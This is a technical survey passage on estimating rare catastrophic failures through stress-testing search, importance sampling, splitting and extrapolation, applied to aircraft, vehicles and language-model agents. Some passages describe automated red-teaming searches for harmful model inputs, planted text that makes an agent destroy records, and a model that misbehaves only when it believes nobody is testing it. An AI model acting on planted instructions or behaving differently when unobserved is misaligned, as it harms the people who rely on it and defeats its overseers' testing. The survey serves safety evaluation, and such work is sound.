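The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so a higher total means a more likely path. The miss distance, *d*, measures how close a run came to failure. For the storage agent, it could be 6 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂). The program can then distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run and use the near miss to guide its search.

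Suppose a backup tool fails in one run in 50, a folder has the wrong label in one run in 100, and nobody checks for a weekend in one run in 4. If the three together destroy the records, that path has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and a total log probability of −9.9. Another path, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, has a total of −11.5. If the reward for failure, *R*_E, is 100, the likelier path scores higher, at 90.1 against 88.5. But if the reward is 0, an ordinary run in which nothing goes wrong scores about −6, better than either path, and the program learns to avoid the catastrophe. The reward for failure therefore has to be large enough that any path the tester wants to find scores higher than an ordinary run.

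Lee and colleagues searched with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the run, the program follows the branches that look best so far.
2. When it reaches a point that isn't in the record, it adds that point.
3. It draws the remaining disturbances at random and lets the run finish.
4. It uses the score to update its estimate for every branch it followed.

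To decide which branch looks best, the program adds a bonus for neglected ones:

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

*Q* is the average score of runs that took disturbance *x* at point *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to that point, *N*(*s*, *x*) is the number of those visits that continued with *x*, and the constant *c* sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 visits to a point, the bonus for a branch tried four times is five times as large as the bonus for a branch tried 100 times. Without this bonus, the program could permanently abandon a good branch after an unlucky first result.

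The search returns the best-scoring path it found. In Lee and colleagues' version, the path is a list of random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Anyone with the simulator can enter the same seeds and reproduce the failure. Replaying the seeds also recreated the software's internal state, so Lee and colleagues could test software without being able to see that state.

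The system they tested always gave the same advice for the same history of inputs, but the responses of an agent built on a language model generally vary. If the search also controls the model's random choices, it has to include their probabilities in the path's likelihood, or it will return ordinary conditions combined with a very unlikely response. If the search leaves those choices to chance, the tester has to run each candidate path many times to estimate how often it ends in catastrophe. A path with a probability of 1 in 20,000 that ends in catastrophe half the time contributes 1 in 40,000 to the total probability of catastrophe.

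### What it found in aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The researchers defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following the system's advice.

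The search found such near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In about six million simulated encounters from a separate safety study, a later prototype had a near collision about once in every 5,700 encounters.

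Most of the failures needed several things to go wrong together. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first advice, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction on how fast to climb, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without anyone pointing it out, which is a useful check on the method.

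Other paths depended on faults in the probability model. In several, a pilot flying level suddenly swerved towards another aircraft as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. The search ranks paths by the model's probabilities, so if the model overestimates how often pilots swerve like this, those paths look too likely.

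They also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, the search returned 27,000 paths, 28 of which contained a near collision. When they searched instead for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't, 39 paths did. Before updating its storage agent, a company could use the same method to look for conditions in which the new version destroys records that the old version would have kept.

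### When the probabilities are missing

Later work applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that tree search found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst cases found so far. The failures it found were also more severe and more likely to occur.

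The main obstacle to wider use is that the method needs a probability for the actions of everyone in the simulation. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) point out in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* that this probability may be impossible to work out when the actions are discrete choices that depend on one another. In their highway simulation, the search directed the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car, each with five possible actions, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step.

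They replaced the probabilities with human judgement. People labelled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or not, a neural network learned to predict the labels, and the search scored higher when it passed through dangerous moments on the way to a crash. In one of two traffic set-ups, the median share of a failed run spent breaking a standard set of safe-driving rules rose from 21% to 32%. Experts on the storage agent could label trajectories in the same way, and would probably find it easier than estimating how often employees write ambiguous instructions. But the search would then return paths that look dangerous to people rather than likely ones, so the tester would have to establish their likelihood separately.

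A search can also produce failures by making the surroundings behave unrealistically. In tests of ship collision avoidance, early searches steered the other vessel from moment to moment and could produce jerky paths that no captain would follow. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, let the search choose only a ship's next waypoint, and only once the ship has reached the previous one. An earlier version of this approach had found near-collisions but no collisions, so the new one controls several ships at once. It also keeps a record of earlier observations, because each one shows only part of the simulator's state. They report that a trained search remained effective when they changed the version of the collision-avoidance system. Reusing a trained search in this way could save testers of AI agents a lot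 of work, since developers update agents often.

### Starting from the moment of collision

Adaptive stress testing looks for the causes of a given failure by simulating forward in time, and most of its runs never reach a failure. In September, *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) introduced COSTER, which starts with the crash and generates the seconds before it in reverse.

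COSTER begins with nine seconds of recorded traffic. A model trained on real driving estimates, for each small patch of road, whether a vehicle is likely to be there and how fast it would be going. COSTER picks the moment when speeds around the target car are hardest to predict, on the grounds that such moments carry a higher risk of collision. It then inserts a new vehicle in a plausible position, touching the target car. A second model extends the new vehicle's path backward in time, adjusting to the surrounding traffic at every step. COSTER samples many such paths, keeps a few representative ones and corrects any movement that a real vehicle couldn't make.

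The table compares COSTER with CAT, SEAL and Adv-BMT. CAT and SEAL alter the paths of vehicles already in the recording. Like COSTER, Adv-BMT works backward, but it places the new vehicle at random. The last two rows show combinations of parts from COSTER and Adv-BMT.

| Method | Recordings that yielded a collision | Added or altered vehicle left the road | Spread of collision points |
|---|---|---|---|
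| CAT | 8.9% | 12.3% | 80.1° |
| SEAL | 8.7% | 19.1% | 70.8° |
| Adv-BMT | 61.2% | 62.3% | 29.9° |
| COSTER | 74.1% | 10.2% | 86.2° |
| Random placement, COSTER's backward model | 63.5% | 51.8% | 31.6° |
| COSTER's placement, Adv-BMT's backward model | 71.8% | 19.4% | 84.1° |

The mixed versions show that most of the improvement comes from choosing a believable crash to start from. When the crash was placed at random, even COSTER's own backward model generated paths that left the road about half the time. An expert scenario for an AI agent would need to be chosen with the same care, because no sensible history leads to an impossible end state.

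Kim and Choi also trained driving programs on the generated crashes. On a set of difficult recordings, these programs collided 22% of the time, compared with 32% for programs trained on unaltered traffic. COSTER handles only collisions between vehicles, and Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may overlook dangers in calm, predictable traffic.

COSTER samples paths that resemble real driving, but it doesn't calculate which path is the most probable. The target car also follows its recorded route to the point of impact, so a generated crash shows how another vehicle could have got there, but not that a particular driving system would have failed to brake. This limitation would matter more for the storage agent, because if someone reconstructed the weekend in reverse from an empty recycle bin on Monday morning, many of the steps would be guesses about what the agent did. The tester would have to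 replay the conditions forward with the real agent and keep only the histories in which it made the guessed choices.

### Sampling many routes instead of one

A search for the single best path tends to return small variations on it. In the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, for example, the 28 near collisions came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting positions. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called GRID, which uses a generative flow network, a model that learns to produce outcomes in proportion to a score. If three routes to a financial crisis have scores of 50, 30 and 20, a search for the maximum returns the first every time, while a generative flow network produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

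GRID generates 12 months of changes in six financial variables, such as interest rates and trading volumes. The score for each sequence is the fall in the American stock market that a separate forecasting model predicts for the following year. Serruya and Katz tested GRID on the crises of 2002, 2008 and 2021 and compared it with two reinforcement-learning methods and random sampling.

GRID's routes had the highest median score in 2002 and 2008 but the lowest in 2021. They were more varied than the other methods' routes in 2008 and 2021, but in 2002 one of the reinforcement-learning methods produced routes more than twice as varied. The average correlation between GRID's 50 highest-scoring routes and what actually happened ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across the three crises, and it was the highest of any method in two of them. However, each crisis took only one path, and a route that differs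 from it may be just as plausible.

The forecasting model was poor. Its *R*² was −0.48, 0.09 and −0.86 in the three periods, where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average every time. Serruya and Katz argue that low values are normal for stock returns and that proportional sampling handles them well because it doesn't rely on a single doubtful peak. In their tests, weaker forecasting models often led to more varied routes. Varied routes are a reasonable safeguard against missing a danger, but they aren't evidence of one, since a sampler with no information would also produce very varied routes.

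GRID also samples routes in proportion to predicted loss, not probability, so a route that appears often in its output isn't necessarily likely. It keeps routes plausible only by limiting how far each variable can move in a month. A tester who wanted likely routes could instead train the network with a score equal to the route's probability if it ends in the scenario region, and zero otherwise. The network would then be trained to produce routes to the catastrophe in proportion to their probability. Training might be hard because nearly every early attempt would score zero.

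### Searching for inputs to language models

Searches of this kind now look for text inputs that lead a language model to a stated outcome. One program proposes inputs and a judge scores the model's responses, as in Petri's audits. The program then uses the scores to choose its next inputs. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does this with tree search, dividing its effort between a broad search for new topics and a local search around known failures. The local search shows whether a failure is a one-off or part of a pattern. In *CART* (2026), adaptive search exposed weaknesses that replaying a fixed set of prompts had under-sampled, especially in the DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models, while Claude was comparatively robust.

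Most of this work is what engineers call falsification, the search for any input that causes a failure. Sitorus and colleagues list it separately from finding the most likely failure, and the difference can change which problem a company fixes first. Suppose one contrived instruction makes the storage agent destroy the records every time, but an employee would write it only once in ten million runs. A vague request to tidy the archive makes up one run in 200 and leads to the same disaster in one case in 100, or one run in 20,000 overall. The vague request causes 500 times as many disasters, but a search for the input with the highest failure rate would return the contrived instruction.

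To find the vague request, the search needs an estimate of how often each kind of instruction occurs, which the tester can get from ordinary usage logs. The search's own record can't replace those logs. *CART* warns that the share of tests its program ran on each type of failure doesn't estimate how common that type is in the real world. For example, prompts that tried to expose the model's identity made up fewer of the tests than the leading categories did, but had the highest failure rate.

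How often an input appears in logs doesn't indicate how likely an attacker is to use it. An attacker who discovers the contrived instruction will use it every time, even if employees almost never would. Testers therefore need two rankings of inputs, one for accidents, based on how likely each input is in ordinary use, and one for attacks, based on how easily an attacker could find and deliver it.

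### How the top-ranked route can mislead

The most likely route may account for very little of the risk. Suppose the most likely route to losing the customer records has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and 100 other routes each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Together, those 100 routes are 20 times as likely as the first, so a safeguard that blocked only the first would prevent less than 5% of the disasters. Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely, can be misleading, and recommend identifying whole regions of dangerous scenarios. Flood and Korenko (2013), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, suggest a grid of well-spread scenarios as a compromise between forward and reverse tests. A simpler remedy is to block each route in the simulator once the search finds it, and repeat the search until the new routes are too improbable to matter.

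The search may also stop at a local optimum, a path that is better than every small variation on it but worse than some very different path. A program that finds that mislabelled folders make the agent lose records can spend its whole budget on folder names and never try a full disk. Starting from both experts' scenarios would help, since they involve different causes. But *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, cautions that searches starting from known failures may only replay them, so it counts only new failures. It also reruns each case with the finished agent, because a case that caused a failure during training may no longer do so.

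Testers who have no idea where the failures are should probably spread their first tests evenly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this as a fallback when the most difficult tasks expose no failures. The storage agent's hardest tasks might be huge migrations between servers, but it could handle those very carefully and make its worst mistakes on routine clean-ups.

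Lee and colleagues say that when their program returned a path without a near collision, they couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed one. Testers can reduce this doubt by building a known fault into a copy of the simulator and checking whether the search finds it. If the fault creates a route to the catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and the search misses it, the search provides little reassurance about natural routes that are equally rare.

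Even a successful search depends on how the tester describes the conditions. If several faults can share a cause, such as an overloaded server, the simulation's state has to include that cause, so that a second fault becomes more likely once the first has occurred. Otherwise the search may rank one of the most likely routes to the catastrophe far too low.

For continuous quantities, the answer also depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale from the earlier sections, the storage agent's most likely delay is one hour. If the tester expresses the same distribution in hours, the peak moves to about nine minutes, because density is probability per unit and a logarithmic unit covers more time at long delays than at short ones. If the tester measures both features on ordinary scales, the most likely catastrophe also moves, from 100,000 copies and 64 hours to about 81,000 copies and 73 hours.

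The shift is small here, but it can reverse the order of two routes with similar densities. Lee and colleagues report densities from about 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹⁹ for their aircraft paths, but these are also only relative measures, not the chances of those encounters. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing ranges before they see which route ranks highest, then comparing the probabilities of those ranges. One such range is a deletion of 50,000 to 200,000 copies that goes unnoticed for 32 to 128 hours, and its probability is the same on every scale.

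## Estimating events too rare to appear in the runs

A backward search can find a route to the catastrophe without showing how often it would happen. If a catastrophe happens once in a million runs, the rule of three gives about three million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a minute per run, that would take one computer nearly six years. Measuring the rate takes far longer. After *n* runs, the relative error in the estimate of a small probability *P* is about 1/√(*nP*), so an error of 10% requires about 100 catastrophes, or 100 million runs.

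Testers can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without doing enough ordinary runs to observe it. They can make the catastrophe artificially common and correct for that, approach it in stages, or extrapolate from milder runs.

### Making the catastrophe common

In importance sampling, the tester draws the conditions for each run from an altered distribution, *q*, in which dangerous conditions are common, instead of the real distribution, *p*. Each catastrophic run then counts in proportion to how much likelier its conditions were in reality than in the altered mix:

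$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \in E]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *x*ᵢ stands for the conditions of run *i*, and *E* is the set of conditions that end in catastrophe.

In the previous section's example, the storage agent causes a catastrophe when a backup tool fails, a folder is mislabelled and the weekend is unsupervised, which happens in 1 run in 20,000. If the tester makes each event happen independently in half of the runs, all three coincide in one run in eight, and each of those runs has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/8) = 0.0004. A thousand runs would contain about 125 catastrophes, giving an estimate of 125 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about 8% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need almost three million runs to be as precise.

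The estimate includes only routes to catastrophe that the altered distribution can produce. Suppose a full disk also makes the agent destroy the records, and one run in 10,000 has a full disk. The true rate of catastrophe is then about 3 in 20,000. If the tester never simulates a full disk, the estimate will settle at 1 in 20,000, a third of the true rate, and its margin of error will keep shrinking as more runs are added.

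Simulating full disks at their natural rate removes the bias but doesn't help much in practice. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs would contain no full disk and give the same low estimate. In the remaining batches, a single run with a full disk would raise the estimate about twentyfold on average. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester with only one batch will probably underestimate the danger.

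Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), added importance sampling to adaptive stress testing at NASA's Ames Research Center. Adaptive stress testing finds individual paths to failure but doesn't estimate the probability of failure, so they took one of these paths and centred the distribution of disturbances on it. At each step, their program drew at random from either this shifted distribution or the original one, which limits how large the importance weights can become.

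When the search has found several paths, the program has to pick one before each run and stay with it. Otherwise, steady gusts from the left for one path and from the right for another would largely cancel out. Lipkis and Agogino also trained failure policies, which are programs that choose a likely and harmful disturbance from any starting state, so testers don't need a new search for each state. In a simulated aircraft landing in gusty wind, they found failures with far fewer samples than plain sampling needed.

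They warn that the estimates tend to be too low when the samples concentrate on one kind of failure, and suggest using plain sampling to set an independent upper limit on the rate. That limit is unlikely to be too low, but it can be far above the true rate. For the storage agent with the full-disk problem, a thousand plain runs without a catastrophe would give a limit of 0.3%, 20 times the true rate.

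### Approaching the catastrophe in stages

Splitting breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If *S* is a score that rises as a run gets closer to disaster, and *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₘ are levels that lead up to it, then:

$$P(S \ge L_m) = P(S \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{m} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1})$$

For the storage agent, the score could be *x*₁ + *x*₂. A score of 9 is well inside the scenario region. It could mean, for example, that the agent deletes three million copies and nobody notices for three weeks. Under the bell curve, about one run in a million scores that high.

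The tester starts with 1,000 random runs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores, all above about 2.4. A program then makes small random changes to the conditions of those runs. It rejects any change that takes the score below 2.4, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps the conditions consistent with the probability model. After 900 new runs, the tester again has 1,000, all above 2.4, and the top tenth of them score above 4.4. Four more rounds raise the threshold to 5.9, 7.1, 8.1 and 9.0. One run in ten passes each of the six thresholds, so the estimated probability of a score above 9.0 is one in a million. This takes 5,500 runs in total. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need over 18 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because each altered run resembles the one it came from.

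For an agent that acts over many steps, the tester can instead save the simulation when a run first reaches a level and start several copies from that point. The copies then diverge because the language model samples its outputs randomly.

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues made runs below a level less likely instead of impossible, so the sampler can follow the slope of the safety score towards failure. They also used a neural network to reshape the distribution at each stage so that neighbouring stages overlap more. They proved that the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity. If each stage keeps a tenth of the runs, a one-in-a-million event takes six stages and a one-in-a-billion event takes nine.

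Sinha and colleagues tried the method on a formally verified controller in unfamiliar conditions, on rocket design, and on a comparison of two learned driving systems, and report that it beat competing techniques. The method requires calculating how the safety score changes with small changes in the conditions, which is hard when the conditions are file names and emails. It also assumes that the tester knows the distribution of conditions, so it can't account for failures outside that distribution.

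Splitting depends heavily on the score. If the score doesn't rise along a route to disaster, the tester will discard the runs heading there. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimates of one event's probability ranged from about 7 to 35 in a million, depending on which layer of the model was used to measure progress and when the method switched to a different measure. The listed errors imply a reference value of about 12 in a million. The highest estimate had a spread four times its size, and with some settings about a quarter of the attempts returned zero.

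### Extrapolating from the worst runs

Both importance sampling and splitting need runs that reach the catastrophe. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, needs only the worst of the ordinary runs. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the part beyond a high threshold *u* has approximately the same form:

$$P(X > u + y) \approx P(X > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

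Here *X* is the score, *y* is the distance past the threshold, and the scale *σ* describes how far runs typically go past it. The tail is thick if the tail index *ξ* is positive, and ends at some maximum if *ξ* is negative. When *ξ* is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

About 1% of the storage agent's runs have a combined score above 4.4, and those runs exceed 4.4 by 0.64 on average. With an index of zero, the formula predicts that 0.085% of runs will reach the scenario region at 6, close to the true figure of 0.078%. For a score of 9, it predicts about eight runs in a million, but the true figure is about one.

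Longer extrapolations can go much further wrong. Suppose that 1% of runs pass the threshold on some other measure of harm, that the scale is 1, and that the scenario lies 10 units beyond the threshold. The answer then depends almost entirely on the tail index:

| Tail index | Probability of reaching the scenario |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the index from 0 to 0.2 makes the catastrophe about 90 times as likely, and lowering it to −0.1 makes it impossible. With 10,000 runs, only 100 pass the threshold, so the standard error of the index is about 1/√100 = 0.1. A tester who estimates an index of zero therefore can't rule out any row of the table. With 250,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the 95% range for the probability of the catastrophe still extends from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

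Deo extrapolates by stretching recorded conditions instead of fitting a curve to outcomes. For a stretch of *s*, each risk factor *z*ⱼ becomes:

$$T_j(z) = z_j\, s^{\kappa_j}, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\log(1+z_j)}{\max_i \log(1+z_i)}$$

Stretching multiplies the largest factor in a sample by *s* and the others by less. With a stretch of 2, the pair (99, 9) becomes (198, 12.7). The analyst then keeps the stretched samples whose losses exceed the chosen threshold, and Deo suggests using the smallest stretch that leaves about 50 of them. Deo proves that, for sufficiently extreme losses, the stretched samples concentrate around the same combinations of factors that are most likely to cause those losses in the original distribution. If the factors have exponential tails, a one-in-a-million loss occurs in about one in a thousand samples after a stretch of 2.

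Deo tested this in June 2026 on a simulated reinsurance market with 30 firms and 10 sources of loss, using between 250 and 1,000 samples. For losses above a level that only one sample in 1,000 exceeds, the method closely reproduced their severity and the number of firms affected. A standard generator, which had the correct distribution for each factor but the wrong dependence between them in the tail, produced no such loss in 100,000 attempts.

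One in 1,000 is still not very rare, and it is close to the storage agent's own rate of catastrophe. Deo also presents the method as a way to generate scenarios, not as an unbiased estimator of their probability. The method assumes that losses grow steadily as the factors grow. A tester could increase the number of files or the hours without supervision and rerun the agent, but could not do the same with a folder's label, which is either right or wrong.

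### Rare outputs of language models

The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, has been looking for ways to estimate the probability of an output without having to find an input that causes it. In a first test, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random text would make each of three small models, with one, two and four layers, produce a particular token (a word or part of one). The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

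One of their methods extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 recordings yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which produce the token even though no recorded input did. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

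Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods like the less accurate one, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when it is highly confident that nobody is testing it could present a similar problem. They acknowledge that a single token is far simpler than the behaviour people worry about, which involves long outputs and actions in the world.

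Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations of the same three models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations systematically gave estimates that were too high. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse than recombination when they penalised underestimates more heavily. For a catastrophe, where a low estimate is the more dangerous error, recombination may be the better choice despite its bias.

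Sampling inside the model may find extreme activations that no real text would produce. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a later paper from the same line of research, uses no samples, but it covers only untrained networks with random weights.

Other researchers keep the question fixed and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. They estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then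 correcting for the change with importance sampling. This method requires access to the model's internals.

The rates were very sensitive to wording, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general toolkit for sampling rare outputs, tested on the readability of children's stories.

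### Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The best-known forecasts come from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This gives them a number to extrapolate even when every sampled answer was harmless. They convert each probability *p* to a score, take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line:

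$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here *ψ*ₙ is the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 above 0.1%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 will exceed about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a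 bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten scores.

They also tested how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The results are encouraging, but the forecasts depend on only ten points, extend over at most three orders of magnitude, and assume that users' queries after release resemble those in the test. Angell and colleagues have since used their more direct estimates of harm in a forecast of this kind, with good results, but they extrapolated only a short way, from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to the other 70%.

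### When the catastrophe has a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that catastrophes are more extreme versions of the near misses. A recent experiment examined a case where they aren't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often 12 models would reply with at least 20,000 tokens to prompts built from random numbers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was about one prompt in 3,000 and took 3,700 calls to the model.

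For one set of prompts to a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, 10% of replies were longer than 440 tokens and 1% were longer than 645. Extrapolating from those two figures with a thick-tailed power law puts the chance of a 20,000-token reply at about 10⁻¹¹. The splitting estimate was 0.0033, about 300 million times higher, because a third of the replies that passed 645 tokens continued past 20,000. Ordinary long replies and runaway replies appear to have different causes, and the lengths of the ordinary ones did not predict how often runaway replies occurred.

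Eshra and colleagues found the runaway replies with splitting because they ran the model at each stage. The average estimates from splitting and plain sampling agreed in four configurations where both could be compared, but the researchers don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates a hundredfold, so the figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but don't predict rates in ordinary use.

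The storage agent could have a similar problem. Suppose that large overnight clean-ups cause nearly all its near misses, and that extrapolating from them gives one catastrophe in two million runs. Suppose also that planted text makes the agent destroy everything in one run in 100,000, and that the agent behaves normally whenever such an attack fails. The true rate is then about 20 times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no successful attack, and the curve would still fit the recorded runs well.

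One defence of extrapolation is that every alternative also makes assumptions. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search can miss failures or return ones too rare to matter. A tester who refuses to extrapolate has only the bound of 3/*n*, which is too loose to be useful for very rare events. Developers can also improve forecasts after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and updating the curve. This defence is good over the range that Jones and colleagues tested, but weaker for catastrophes caused by an agent, because the probability of a sentence can vary smoothly from query to query, while a set of records may be either intact or gone.

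Testers can settle some of this disagreement with data. A tester with 100,000 recorded runs can fit the curve to a random 1,000 and check whether it predicts the worst of the rest. The tester can also take the runs past each of several thresholds and sort them by cause. If planted text accounts for 1% of the runs past one threshold, 5% past the next and 25% past the one after that, it will probably account for most of the runs past more extreme thresholds, and each cause needs its own curve.

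Neither check can detect a cause that produces no near misses. To look for one, the tester can take a catastrophic path from the backward search and weaken its conditions step by step, for example by making the planted instruction vaguer. If the damage shrinks gradually, milder versions of the same failure should show up in ordinary runs, and the tester can extrapolate from them. If the damage drops from total to none in a single step, the tester has to estimate the probability of that route directly, by importance sampling around the path.

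## How learned simulators misrepresent extreme events

Backward search, importance sampling and splitting all put the tested system into conditions it rarely meets in practice, so they need a simulator that responds correctly in those conditions. A learned simulator may not, because its training recordings contain few of the extreme events that reverse stress tests target.

### How a learned simulator works

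Developers collect recordings of some part of the world and train a neural network to predict each moment from the ones before it. To run a simulation, they give the network a starting state, take its prediction, and feed that prediction back in as the next starting state. In a weather model called FourCastNet, for example, each step is:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the global atmosphere in 20 variables, Δ*t* is six hours, and *θ* stands for the numbers the network learned in training. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

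A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Waymo (2026) uses one to test its self-driving cars. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and it produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or, with a written instruction, the weather. The examples in Waymo's announcement include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, which its cars have almost never encountered in nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving. The model learned about them mostly from the videos used to train Genie 3. The announcement gives no figures for how closely these scenes match real ones, and such figures would be hard to obtain for a tornado.

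A language model that plays a user or a software tool, as in Petri's audits, is also a learned simulator, but a more complex one than a learned traffic simulator, which predicts only how vehicles move. The tester describes the tool, and the model writes a response like those in its training data. If the tool is a storage system, no real files exist, and the conversation is the only record of what the simulated storage system contains.

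*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models, 163 of which presented a working model. Only six of those models let a program look up the state of objects or physical quantities during a run. With the others, a tester who needs a feature such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian has to estimate it from the generated images, which adds another source of error.

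### A robot tested inside a video model

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, turned the video generator Veo 2 into a simulator for a two-armed robot by training it further on recordings of robots at work. Given a picture of the scene and a planned sequence of arm positions, the simulator generates the video that the robot's four cameras would record. The robot's control program uses this video to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed its task.

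The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials with real robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of the control program accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. When the team introduced unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds, the predictions were again too low, although for the best version of the program they had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates across these changes. The simulator is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions than for estimating how often either one fails.

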